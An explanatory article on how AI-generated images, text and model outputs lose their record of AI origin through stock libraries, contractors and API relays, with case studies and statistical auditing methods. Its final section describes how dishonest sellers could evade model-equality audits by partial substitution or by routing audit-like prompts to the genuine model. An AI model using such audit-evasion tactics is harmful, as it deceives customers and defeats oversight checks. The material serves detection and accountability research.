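# Provenance Laundering through Intermediaries and AI Accountability

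## What provenance laundering is

Provenance laundering happens when an output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system loses the record of its AI origin before it reaches the people who use it, and the name or assurance of an intermediary, a party between the system and those people, replaces the record. The output may be a picture, text, software or a chatbot's answer. The intermediary may be a stock library, a contractor, a reseller, or a company that builds products on another firm's model through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests to the model over a network. A handover is the transfer of an output from one party to the next.

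Provenance laundering is part of the study of AI accountability because someone misled or injured by an AI output usually deals only with the last party in the chain. To trace the earlier parties, that person needs the output's provenance, meaning which system made it, who ran that system, and what anyone has done to the output since. Companies and lawmakers have proposed several ways to address this. A provider can attach a signed statement of origin to the file or embed a hidden but detectable signal in the content. Buyers and regulators can require suppliers to disclose their use of AI, and liability rules can determine who pays when nobody can show where an output came from.

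### One image, four handovers

For example, a freelancer asks a commercial image service for a photorealistic picture of a flooded shopping street and receives one. The model provider, the company that runs the model, now has a log entry with the account, the wording of the request and the time. It may also have attached a signed note of origin to the file, but it does not know what the freelancer wants the picture for.

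The freelancer crops the picture, warms the colours, saves a new copy and uploads it to a stock library, leaving the form's box for AI-generated work empty. The library now has a contributor's name, payment details, an upload date and the empty box. It does not have the freelancer's account name at the image service, and has no reason to think such an account exists. A design agency then licenses the picture for a page about flood insurance, and its files contain a licence number and the library's terms. The agency delivers the finished page to a newspaper, whose picture desk has an invoice and a credit line naming the library.

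Now a reader complains that the street never flooded. The newspaper can ask the agency, the agency can ask the library, and the library can write to the freelancer, who may not reply. The answer is in the provider's log, but the newspaper doesn't know which provider to ask, and the provider is unaware that the newspaper printed the picture.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call this limit the "accountability horizon". A party generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with in turn, but may see nothing beyond that. They were describing software services that feed data to one another, but the pattern carries over. If everyone can see two steps, the newspaper and the provider can each see as far as the library, but they can't see each other. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests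 that commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason knowledge of risks stays with each member of an AI supply chain. Outsiders can do little to fill the gap because, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes, researchers have documented few of the relationships between the organisations involved.

### Four questions in one complaint

The reader's complaint runs together four questions that call for different evidence.

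- **Did an AI system make the picture?** The freelancer knows. Everyone further along has only the empty box.
- **Which model made it?** This matters once several services can produce much the same picture. Signed metadata may name a model, but *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026) points out that such metadata does not itself establish a link between an output and the model behind it. The signature protects a statement about the pixels.
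- **Which account requested it?** Only the provider's logs can normally settle this, and an account is still not a person, since people share accounts and steal them.
- **Who must answer for the result?** No inspection of the file will settle this. It depends on roles, contracts and law.

Identifying the account that made an image normally also identifies the model and shows that AI was used, because the provider's log records all three. But knowing that AI made the picture of the flooded street does not identify the account, which could belong to any customer of any image service. None of these facts alone determines who is responsible. The newspaper may owe its readers a correction regardless of who made the picture, and even a complete log entry would not establish how much blame falls on the freelancer, the library's checks or the editor who wrote the caption. *Regulating autonomous and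 agentic AI* argues for dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. Provenance supplies some of the facts needed for that division.

### Provenance and its neighbours

Provenance concerns a file's history, while authenticity concerns whether the content truthfully shows what it appears to show. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in nearly the same words in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. A perfect record could establish which model generated a picture of a flooded street, and when, but the flood would still not be real. A genuine photograph of a flood ten years ago, with its camera record intact, misleads readers if a newspaper prints it as last week's. Collomosse and Parsons (2024), in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, cite human rights organisations that say most visual misinformation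 consists of unaltered images presented out of context. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft warn that valid provenance does not prove content true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in whoever signed the record.

Writers use "authenticity" and "provenance" differently, which causes some of the confusion. Chandra (2024), in *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity*, defines "content authenticity" as transparent information about an image's origin, context or authorship, which is largely what other writers mean by provenance. *Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape* (2026) separates authenticity from provenance and treats integrity and accountability as further layers.

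Attribution links an outcome to the actor who brought it about, but accountability also requires someone to whom that actor must answer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) builds on the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, under which an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. An accountability arrangement must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. In the flooded street example, the newspaper might be accountable to a press regulator for a misleading picture once a reader complains. The provider's log could help with attribution, but it would not create the obligation or the body that enforces it.

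Cooper and colleagues describe liability as "related but not identical" to accountability. The accountable party answers for what happened, while the liable party, who may be someone else, compensates the victim. Under strict liability, a court can order a party to pay without proof of fault. In the image chain, the agency might owe the newspaper money under a warranty it gave in good faith, while the freelancer, who knew the truth, is never contacted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that writers frequently conflate responsibility with liability and so overlook other aspects of responsibility, such as the duty to give an answer.

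### Two conditions

Provenance laundering requires both that an output is handed over without the record of its AI origin and that the intermediary's own name or assurance takes the record's place.

Either one alone is less serious. A careful picture editor will hesitate over a file that arrives with no history, and a library that adds its name beside an intact record has only credited itself. When both happen, the newspaper receives a picture with a reputable name on it and doesn't notice that its history is missing. The picture desk treats the library's name as evidence of how the picture came into being, although it is not. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes a similar fault in software, where a claim gains standing by passing through a tool even though nothing has tested it.

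The metaphor comes from money laundering, by way of journalism. In *Information Laundering and Globalized Media*, Arjomand describes how three leading Indian newspapers reprinted a story in December 1972 from the Kuwaiti daily *Al Siyassa* about CIA plots to assassinate Indira Gandhi. The story was Soviet propaganda, but the reputations of the newspapers that carried it made it credible. *Al Siyassa* was known for its independence, and its editor was thought to be pro-Western. Communist members of the Indian parliament used the report to demand an official investigation. Arjomand writes that such intermediaries may be "knowing conspirators or unwitting accomplices".

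The definition therefore does not require intent. Some writers include it, as when the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence's *Information Laundering in Germany* defines information laundering as a stratagem of hostile actors. That works for studying propaganda campaigns but less well for supply chains, because the newspaper is in the same position whether the freelancer lied, forgot the box or misread the form, and because nobody can establish a person's intent before finding that person. A drawback of leaving intent out is that "laundering" sounds like an accusation, yet the definition also covers a library that was merely careless. Intent becomes relevant when a forum decides who deserves blame.

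The looser usage has precedent. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) define "license laundering" as the stripping or replacement of the rights and obligations attached to a dataset or model as it moves downstream, with no mention of motive. One of their examples is a small language model under the Apache-2.0 licence, which allows almost any reuse. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have terms that bind anything made from them. The 1,656 applications that use the model inherit a label that reflects none of this. Their definition requires either stripping or replacement, while provenance laundering requires both. The phrase "provenance laundering" has no settled meaning yet. *Preserving Trust in AI Knowledge Ecosystems* uses it for the way a model's pretrained knowledge can enter answers supposedly based on a heritage collection.

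### Hard cases

A social media platform whose software strips metadata from every upload meets the first condition but does not, on its own, meet the second. It removes the record but doesn't vouch for the picture, which appears under the name of whoever posted it. The case becomes laundering if that person presents the picture as a photograph, or if a news site copies it and credits the platform as its source, because an assurance then replaces the missing record.

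Ghostwriting replaces one name with another by design. If the ghostwriter writes without AI, the text has no AI origin to lose, so the definition does not apply. If the ghostwriter uses a model and presents the text to the client as personal work, laundering occurs at that handover. If the client knows a model was used but tells the publisher that none was, laundering occurs at the handover to the publisher. The test applies to each handover separately, so one chain can contain both an honest step and a laundered one.

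The most awkward case is the person who heavily edits an AI draft. Provenance includes what people have done to an output since its creation, so editing adds to the history without erasing the earlier entry. On that reading, an editor who rewrites most of a model's draft and passes it on as unaided work has laundered it, even if hardly a sentence survives. Many people will find that too strict. A threshold, say half the words, would soften it, but nobody can apply one without the missing record. The definition does not cover ordinary retouching. Kaptur's *The Line We Haven't Drawn* mentions a designer who asks an AI tool to remove a background and a phone that silently reconstructs a sky. A photograph with an AI-cleaned background still began in a camera, so dropping the note about the background loses part of its provenance but not an AI origin. A growing number of works fall between the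 retouched photograph and the rewritten draft. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic, and such works may have no single origin.

A contractor who lies about using AI clearly meets both conditions and also gives the buyer a false assurance. The lie changes blame and the buyer's legal position, but the buyer can trace nothing beyond the contractor either way.

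Finally, some companies sell another firm's model under their own brand. Cobbe and colleagues mention exam-proctoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition, and copywriting software that repackages OpenAI's GPT-3. When such a product is openly AI-powered, the rebranding hides which model it uses but not the fact that it uses AI, so only the model's identity is laundered.

### The objection from ordinary trade

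Businesses often conceal their sources without being accused of laundering, which raises the question of why AI output should be treated differently. Supermarkets sell biscuits under their own label without naming the bakery, and newspapers run lightly rewritten press releases and agency copy. Arjomand concedes that there is nothing close to an international consensus on where normal business ends and unethical concealment of sources begins.

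The objection holds for many cases. If the newspaper had used a generated pattern of raindrops as a page border, the two conditions might have been met without making anyone worse off. Arjomand proposes a useful measure, which is how much the audience's interpretation would change if the sourcing were disclosed. It would hardly change for the border, just as the name of the bakery rarely changes what a shopper has bought. It would change almost completely for the flooded street, because readers take a photorealistic image of a flooded street as evidence that a street flooded.

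The second difference is whether the record can be retrieved. The supermarket hides the bakery from shoppers but keeps the invoices and batch numbers, so it can trace the biscuits back up the chain if they make someone ill. In the image chain, neither the newspaper's supplier nor that supplier's own supplier ever had a record of where the image came from. In this respect, the company that rebrands a model resembles the supermarket more than the stock library does, because it knows whose model it pays for.

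But the supermarket also stands behind the biscuits, and a company that rebrands an AI service seems less able to do the same. Cobbe and colleagues found that AI providers typically use their service agreements to disclaim legal accountability for how their services are used, while the customers who deploy those services lack access to the models and often to basic information about their training and testing. The company whose brand is on the product may therefore be unable to explain it, and its contract may prevent it from passing complaints on to the provider.

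### How long a record survives

Suppose the origin record survives each of the four handovers with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It then reaches the newspaper with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. For *n* handovers and a survival rate of *p*, the probability is *p*ⁿ. So even when each party is fairly diligent, the chain can lose the record more often than it preserves it. For the record to survive all four handovers nine times in ten, each party would have to keep it about 97.4% of the time.

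Independence is a simplification, and dropping it can change the answer substantially. With the same keep rate of 0.8 at every handover, the record survives in 80% of chains if the failures all fall on the same chains, but in 20% if every failure falls on a different chain. A more realistic case lies between these extremes. If half the chains run between careful firms that never lose a record, and half between careless firms that keep it 60% of the time, the average keep rate is still 0.8, but the record survives in (1 + 0.6⁴)/2, or about 56%, of chains.

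The licence study offers the nearest measurement. Jewitt and colleagues traced chains from a training dataset to a model to an application, and in 87,639 of them all three carried a recognised licence. A licence category disappeared at the first handover in 32.0% of these chains and at the second in 13.6%. These figures include the 8.1% of chains with losses at both, nearly twice the 4.4% expected if the losses were independent. Losses therefore cluster in the same chains, which would put survival above what the simple formula predicts. However, licence labels are only an analogy for AI-origin records, and the sample covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

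The same data are evidence against using a single keep rate. Permissive licences, which impose few obligations, survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every category with substantial obligations survived in less than 7%. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers who encounter a term they cannot satisfy probably relabel their own work as permissive or drop the licence. If sellers expect an AI label to reduce their sales, they have a similar reason to drop it, so a keep rate of 0.8 may be too high.

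The formula also leaves out the possibility of recovering a lost record. Collomosse and Parsons describe systems that recover a stripped record by matching the image, or a hidden identifier inside it, against a stored copy. If this works for half of the lost records, the newspaper's chance of having the record rises from 0.41 to about 0.70. Recovery depends on somebody having stored the record, and an image match that finds nothing cannot show whether the picture lost its record or never had one.

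## Stock libraries and contractors: how AI origin drops out of view

An AI-made picture can reach a newspaper unlabelled because someone dropped the label on the way, or because nobody declared that AI made it. The documented cases include both. A more durable label would have helped only in cases where someone had applied one.

### Adobe Stock's war images

Adobe Stock is an online library where photographers and artists upload pictures for customers to license. In 2022 it became the first major stock service to accept AI-generated submissions. By November 2023 it was selling photorealistic AI-generated pictures of the war between Israel and Hamas, as the Australian news site Crikey first reported.

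One of the images, which showed a missile attack on a city, was titled "Conflict between Israel and Palestine generative AI". The contributor had declared it AI-made on upload, and Adobe had marked it as such on its own site. The record of its origin therefore passed from contributor to library, but was lost at the next step, when a handful of small news sites, blogs and newsletters ran the picture without mentioning AI. Crikey could not tell whether they knew it was AI-made.

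In Vice's *Adobe Is Selling AI-Generated Images of Violence in Gaza and Israel*, Adobe defended itself by saying that the images were labelled both at submission and at sale, which seems to be accurate. But the label appeared beside the picture on Adobe's web page, so a publisher who used the picture without its title or label omitted the record of its AI origin. Craig Peters, the chief executive of Getty Images, made much the same criticism in The Washington Post's *These look like prizewinning photos. They’re AI fakes* (2023), saying that anyone using such images could easily remove the labels. Getty competes with Adobe and bans AI images from its library, so Peters had a commercial interest in making this criticism, but it fits what happened.

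This picture was fairly easy to trace because the labelled original was still on sale and its title identified it as AI-generated. Others can be harder. When Crikey ran AI-made images through Google's reverse image search, it got similar-looking real photographs, which could persuade a hurried editor that the AI-made image was genuine.

The damage seems to have been small, as The Washington Post found no sign that the picture had misled many people. The contributor, who had followed the rules, stood to earn 33% of each sale, a share that TechSpot's *AI-generated images from Israel-Hamas conflict sold on Adobe Stock* put at between 33 cents and $26.40 a download.

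Other contributors had apparently not followed the rules. When the Post searched for "Gaza", more than 3,000 of about 13,000 results had an AI label, but several of the top results looked AI-made and had none. Their origin apparently went unrecorded when contributors submitted them, so a buyer could not have learned it from the labels. The Post's reporters were judging by eye and may have been wrong about individual pictures.

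Adobe responded by banning AI content whose title implies that it shows an actual newsworthy event. Hayward (2023) announced the rule to contributors on 22 November in *Clarification on generative AI submission guidelines*. The rule restricts the words attached to a picture but leaves the picture itself on sale. In 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Designers Complain AI is Making Stock Photo Websites ‘Unusable’*, the first result for "Israel Hamas" was still an AI-generated explosion, now titled "Airstrike on the city, burning houses".

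### Labels, filters and the "AI-free" promise

Adobe still relies mainly on contributors to say what they have uploaded. Adobe's *Generative AI photo submission guidelines*, last updated in September 2026, tell them to mark AI-made photos during submission. Adobe (2024) also said it had tripled its moderation team and audited its existing collection with new technology, reclassifying or removing more than 100,000 items. That total covers every kind of breach of its new policies, so it does not show how many were unlabelled AI images.

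Customers can ask Adobe's search to exclude AI-made images, but the filter can remove only those that Adobe's records identify as AI-made. Designers complained in 2025 that AI images kept getting through. PetaPixel quoted one whose impression was that the filter was "only about 50% effective" and another who noticed the problem only after downloading a file and seeing its "unfinished, uncanny edges".

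Suppose a third of the results for a search are AI-made and a filter for AI images catches half of them. The AI images that remain amount to a sixth of the original results, and the images that are not AI-made amount to two thirds, so one in five of the filtered results is AI-made. If the filter catches nine in ten, the share falls to one in 21. The buyer sees the same filter setting in both cases.

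The assumption of one third roughly matches the figure in iStock's *Navigating the Risks of AI‑Generated Images in Stock Photo Libraries*, which reports about 225 million AI images on Adobe Stock, or more than a third of the whole library. iStock, a competitor of Adobe, estimated this from its own searches of Adobe's site, apparently in January 2025. Adobe does not seem to have published a count, and its 2024 account of its AI policies gives none.

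Even if every contributor complied fully, some AI work would go unlabelled. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, as of June 2026, require a label on everything created with generative AI software. Other work edited with AI tools in Photoshop or Illustrator needs the label only if the tools changed, augmented or added a primary subject. Contributors need not declare that they extended a background, for any reason, or removed distracting people. Much of this is ordinary retouching, but a contributor could also generate most of a landscape image without having to label it, if the generated part counts as background.

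iStock takes the opposite approach and promises that its creative library contains no AI-generated imagery. The promise covers what is in the library and cannot cover what customers do next. Juniper (2026), in *Always AI-free” says iStock*, pointed out in October that iStock also encourages customers to use its AI tools to remove backgrounds and change what is in a photo. A designer who does so and sends the result to a client has a picture from an "AI-free" library that a model has partly made. If the designer mentions only the library, iStock's promise now vouches for something it never covered.

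According to iStock, Shutterstock does not let contributors upload AI images, but it does add images that customers generate with its own tool to its library. iStock does not mention that this can make images easier to trace. Because Shutterstock runs the tool, it can record which customer made which image, whereas Adobe has to rely on what contributors tell it.

### The SalamPix photographs

News agencies handle too many pictures to question each one. DW, the German international broadcaster, received an average of 140,000 images a day from agencies in early 2026, according to *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026). Kaptur reports that the Dutch agency ANP receives around 60,000 a day from 129 partners, and explains that agencies therefore vet a supplier once and treat everything it later sends as verified.

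SalamPix, an Iranian photo agency, had passed that check. During Iran's war with the United States and Israel in early 2026, it supplied pictures to the French agency Abaca Press, which distributed them to ANP and to three German image agencies, dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. The Dutch broadcaster RTL got the pictures from ANP, and the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* got them from the German agencies. DW also used SalamPix pictures. Each recipient had a caption and the name of an established supplier.

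It is unclear who at the start of this chain knew that AI was involved. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* reports that an Iranian photographer admitted supplying pictures from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labelling their source. This admission does not establish whether the photographer knew that a model had made some of the pictures.

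After a tip from the Belgian agency Belga, ANP examined the files' metadata, ran forensic checks, blocked about 1,000 SalamPix images and warned RTL. *Der Spiegel* then hired the forensics firm Neuramancer to test five suspect pictures. The firm classified three as probably AI-generated, found traces of the image generator Flux 2 in a fourth, and cleared the fifth. ANP blocked the 1,000 images because it no longer trusted their supplier, and they probably include genuine photographs. Newsrooms had to publish corrections and were embarrassed, and SalamPix lost its outlets when the agencies cut it off.

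DW's fact-checkers also reviewed older SalamPix pictures. One, captioned as showing a protest in November 2022, had deformed hands and other faults typical of image generators at that time. If SalamPix supplied it around the date in the caption, it was in agency databases for more than three years before anyone examined it closely.

### The summer reading list

In February 2025 Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, put together a summer guide called "Heat Index" for King Features, a Hearst company that syndicates comics and columns to newspapers. He used AI and did not check the results. King Features had a strict policy against AI-made material and says he did not disclose his use of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer printed the guide on 15 May and the Chicago Sun-Times on 18 May.

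It is unclear what King Features did with the text before the newspapers received it. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, could not establish who at the company was responsible for editing it. The newspapers did not edit it. Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, told 404 Media that it had never reviewed inserts from King Features because "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process" (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The Philadelphia Inquirer's newsroom also had no part in the guide, according to the paper's article *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025), although the paper's name was on the cover.

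The reading list reached readers without Buscaglia's or King Features' name, so it looked like the Sun-Times' own guide. It carried no byline, and Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) noted that the paper's cover did not mark the section as licensed content. Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, later treated this as a failing in its own right, calling it "equally unacceptable" that the paper had not told readers the section came from outside its newsroom. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem* quotes her statement.

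Readers noticed the problem because they could look the books up. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that only five of the 15 titles were real and that the others included a climate novel falsely attributed to Isabel Allende. Buscaglia admitted using AI when 404 Media asked, and later named ChatGPT and Claude among the tools, according to PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*.

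King Features ended its relationship with the writer. The Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for the edition, and it suffered most of the public ridicule for a section it had bought from outside. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* quotes an apology in which Bell wrote that the paper had become "the poster child" for AI going wrong, "even though it wasn't our actual work."

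### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A buyer can know that a contractor is using AI and still not know which parts of the work the AI produced. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for welfare recipients. The department agreed to let Deloitte analyse the system's code with ChatGPT-based tools hosted on the department's systems.

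In a letter of 2 September 2025 that the Department of Finance has released, Deloitte explained that before delivery its team had also given generative AI tools, ChatGPT and the in-house MyAssist, a source list and draft citations to complete in the right style, and had used them to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff reviewed the output but missed some errors. The department published the 237-page report in July, unaware that AI had completed some of its footnotes.

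Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, found that the report was "full of fabricated references" and told the media. On 22 August a journalist sent the department examples, including two books whose supposed author confirmed they did not exist.

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the "nature and cause" of the errors. Letters released by that client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, contradict this. The department wrote on 8 September that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to generative AI. It added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and it demanded the return of the final instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11.

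Deloitte sent a revised report on 26 September. Its covering letter lists the changes: corrected footnotes, a revised case summary, edits for clarity, and a new note in the methodology about the AI tools the department had agreed to. The letter does not mention the tools Deloitte had blamed for the errors. Anyone relying on that list would learn that AI had helped analyse the code and might assume the bad footnotes were human mistakes.

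Deloitte repaid less than a quarter of a A$440,000 contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (Australian Greens, 2025), a press release from a party critical of the firm. Deloitte (2025) apologised on 14 October and accepted that proper review and oversight "were not followed", though it had stood by the report's findings throughout.

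### *Lacey v. State Farm*

The fullest record of AI origin going missing comes from a court case, because the people involved had to describe each step under oath. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), a dispute with an insurer in the federal trial court for central California, the plaintiff had lawyers at two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. The court record includes their declarations and the sanctions order that followed.

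A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief. On 9 April 2025 the lawyer emailed the outline to two lawyers at K&L Gates without saying where its case citations came from. The associate who turned it into a draft had once worked at Ellis George, knew the firm's standards and assumed that someone there had already checked the citations. The associate verified the cases from their own research but not those in the outline.

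The draft went back to Ellis George, which took responsibility for finalising and filing it. A second K&L Gates lawyer presumed that this would include checking the citations, but it didn't. So the lawyer who knew about the AI tools handled the text before and after it passed through K&L Gates, which restricted its own lawyers' access to AI tools and never asked whether anyone else had used them.

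The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle disputes over evidence. He received the brief on 14 April, looked up the cases and could not confirm two of them. The lawyers refiled the brief the same day without those two cases but with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. In their email, they called the problem inadvertent. Wilner learned of the AI use only after he ordered a fuller explanation. About nine of the original 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

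Wilner ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them, struck the briefs and denied the plaintiff the documents she had sought. She therefore lost part of her case, although the order describes her as "clearly not at fault". K&L Gates had to pay part of the sum even though its lawyers had not known about the AI, because they had failed to check the research even after a warning. Wilner also admitted that he had been persuaded, or at least intrigued, by the invented authorities and had nearly put them into a judicial order, where later lawyers would have found them under a court's name.

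### How the origin came to light

Errors in the content gave away most of these cases: books nobody could buy, articles their supposed authors had not written, rulings missing from a legal database, and hands with the wrong fingers. Tobitt (2026) records a 2026 exception in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such incidents for the trade publication Press Gazette. The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, published an AI-written column under a fake author's name and suspected nothing until the author sent an invoice in a different name. *Wired* had caught another supposed freelancer the same way in 2025.

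In the contractor cases, the work was quick to trace once somebody asked. King Features knew its freelancer, the department knew Deloitte, and K&L Gates knew who had sent the outline. These chains were short, and each party had a contract or an email from the party before it. The picture of the flooded street would be harder to trace, because its contributor might not reply.

But the commercial records led only to a person, and the AI origin came out because that person admitted it. Buscaglia admitted it to a reporter, Deloitte in a letter, and the Ellis George lawyer in a signed declaration, along with which he handed over the outline. Had they blamed a careless assistant instead, the invented sources would still have been strong grounds for suspicion, but nobody downstream had a record that could contradict that explanation. There may be no one to ask about the fake columnist. The published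 accounts of these cases don't mention a model provider's logs, which would have identified the user account without anyone's cooperation.

The Adobe picture differs from the other cases because its origin was public all along. Credentials or watermarks embedded in the file might have shown that origin to the small news sites, and might have helped ANP identify pictures that came straight from a generator. They would have helped little with the reading list, the footnotes or the legal outline, because people typed or pasted a model's words into their own documents. The missing step in those cases was asking the supplier about AI, and in the Deloitte case even an agreement about AI did not cover the use that went wrong.

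### Why the cases give no rate

None of this shows how often AI origin is lost. A case becomes known only when someone notices it, so ten known cases could be ten out of twelve or out of ten thousand. Tobitt asks readers to send in incidents the tracker has missed, which is a good way to collect examples but not to estimate how common they are.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Suppose contractors deliver 1,000 pieces of undisclosed AI work, and 50 of them contain an invented source. If people catch 40% of those 50 but only 1% of the other 950, about 30 cases become public. Roughly two thirds of those involve an invented source, compared with 5% of all the pieces. These numbers are hypothetical, but actual case reports probably also make undisclosed AI work look rarer and more error-prone than it is. If models invent fewer sources in future, fewer cases will surface even if contractors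 are no more open than before.

Kaptur describes a survey that comes closer to measuring a rate. Lars Bauernschmitt of the Hochschule Hannover, a German university, questioned 534 people across the picture industry in 2026 and found that 23.6% of media outlets had unintentionally published AI-generated content, up from 18.6% a year earlier. Outlets can report only what they have discovered, so the true share among those surveyed is probably higher, and better detection could explain some of the rise. The figure also counts an outlet with one such picture the same as an outlet with hundreds. To learn what share of delivered work has lost the record of its AI origin, a researcher would need a random sample of that work and a way to trace each item's origin without relying on the supplier's word.

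## APIs and resellers: which model is behind the service

A model provider can use its logs to identify the customer behind an output only if that customer bought from the provider directly. Many customers instead buy from a relay, also called a gateway or router, a company that forwards requests to many firms' models. The provider may then be unable to identify the customer, who may also be mistaken about which model they are using.

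### How a request travels

Suppose a travel agency runs a chatbot on its website and buys access to the model behind it from a relay. When a visitor types a question, the agency's software adds instructions and sends the relay a request naming the model the agency wants. The relay chooses a service, forwards the request to it, and returns the answer with a model name and a count of tokens, the pieces of text that providers bill by.

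The relay can read or change any of this, even when the connections are encrypted. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption protects each connection separately, and the relay decrypts the request before sending it on. The relay can therefore rewrite the agency's instructions, use a different model or edit the answer. It also controls the model name and token count it reports. Some changes are routine, such as converting a request to another format or using a backup model that the customer has accepted.

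Each party can log a different part of the exchange. The agency has the visitor's question, the time and the name of the model it requested. The provider has the text it received, the model it ran and the account that paid, which is the relay's. Only the relay can record both the agency's account and the provider that handled the request, so anyone tracing an answer in either direction needs the relay to have kept that record and to be willing to share it. If the freelancer in the flooded street example had used a relay, the provider's log would have identified the relay but not the freelancer. Some gateways avoid this problem by forwarding the customer's own key, the code that identifies an account, so that the provider logs the customer.

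### Four arrangements

Companies stand between a customer and a model in at least four ways, which hide different things.

| Arrangement | What the seller tells the customer | What answers | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed wrapper | The product runs on a named model | That model | Often the end user's identity, from the provider's log |
| Undisclosed rebrand | The product is the seller's own AI | Another firm's model, perhaps with further training | The model's name |
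| Silent substitution | The product runs on a named model | A different model, usually a cheaper one | The real model's name, with a false one in its place |
| Resold access | The customer gets a named model, often at a discount or in a region where the provider does not sell | Perhaps that model | The customer's identity, behind the reseller's account or a stolen one |

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) treats Azure OpenAI and OpenRouter as documented channels because both publish the route a request takes. A customer of either can at least find out which company is supposed to be running the model. A seller that rebrands a model without disclosing it makes no claim about which model it is, so the customer has nothing specific to check.

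Silent substitution launders the model's identity, but it may not be fraud. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes. Resold access hides the customer's identity from the provider, which receives the request under the name of someone who did not write it, though the model may be exactly as advertised. One service can do both, and a customer who bought access through someone else's account is poorly placed to complain to the provider about the model.

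### Comparing a service with the real model

A customer who suspects that a service has substituted another model cannot confirm it by reading a few answers, because the same model can answer a question differently each time. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each prompt, and tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

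Their preferred test takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. It then compares the average agreement inside each set with the average agreement between the sets:

distance = agreement within the service's answers + agreement within the reference answers − 2 × agreement between the two

Suppose two answers from the service match at 30 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the reference, but an answer from the service matches one from the reference at only 24. Ignoring a scaling factor, the distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12. If one model had produced all the answers, all three averages would be about 30 and the distance would be close to zero.

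To judge whether 12 is large, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate the distance each time. Shuffling removes any real difference between the sets. If only three shuffles in 1,000 give a distance of 12 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the original result.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. The alterations included watermarking and quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save money. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. Complete swaps of one model for another were easier to catch, and the test detected all of them except some within Meta's Llama family, where the rate fell to about 75%.

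"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests, run in summer 2024, of four Llama models sold by nine companies. The tests covered 31 endpoints, each being one model as served by one company, and flagged 11 whose outputs appeared to differ from those of the weights Meta released. At the 1% false-alarm rate used, 31 endpoints serving the original weights would produce less than one flag on average, so most of the differences were probably real. Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

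A flag meant that an endpoint differed from the weights Meta had published. Quantisation alone could cause that, and only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would change the answers. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

### Sellers who expect a test

The test works less well against a seller who is trying to pass it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined several ways a seller could do this. The simplest is to substitute another model for only some requests. When a simulated seller sent 20% of requests to a quantised copy of a large Llama model and the rest to the original, the test flagged the seller about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest one. A seller could also watch for prompts that look like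 an audit and send those to the original model.

Other methods were easier to defeat. Asking a model its name fails when the seller adds a system prompt (a hidden instruction placed before the user's message) telling it to give a different one. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised copy, but they did no better than chance. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% accuracy with the same kind of classifier on text from different models, so the method fails mainly on subtle substitutions.

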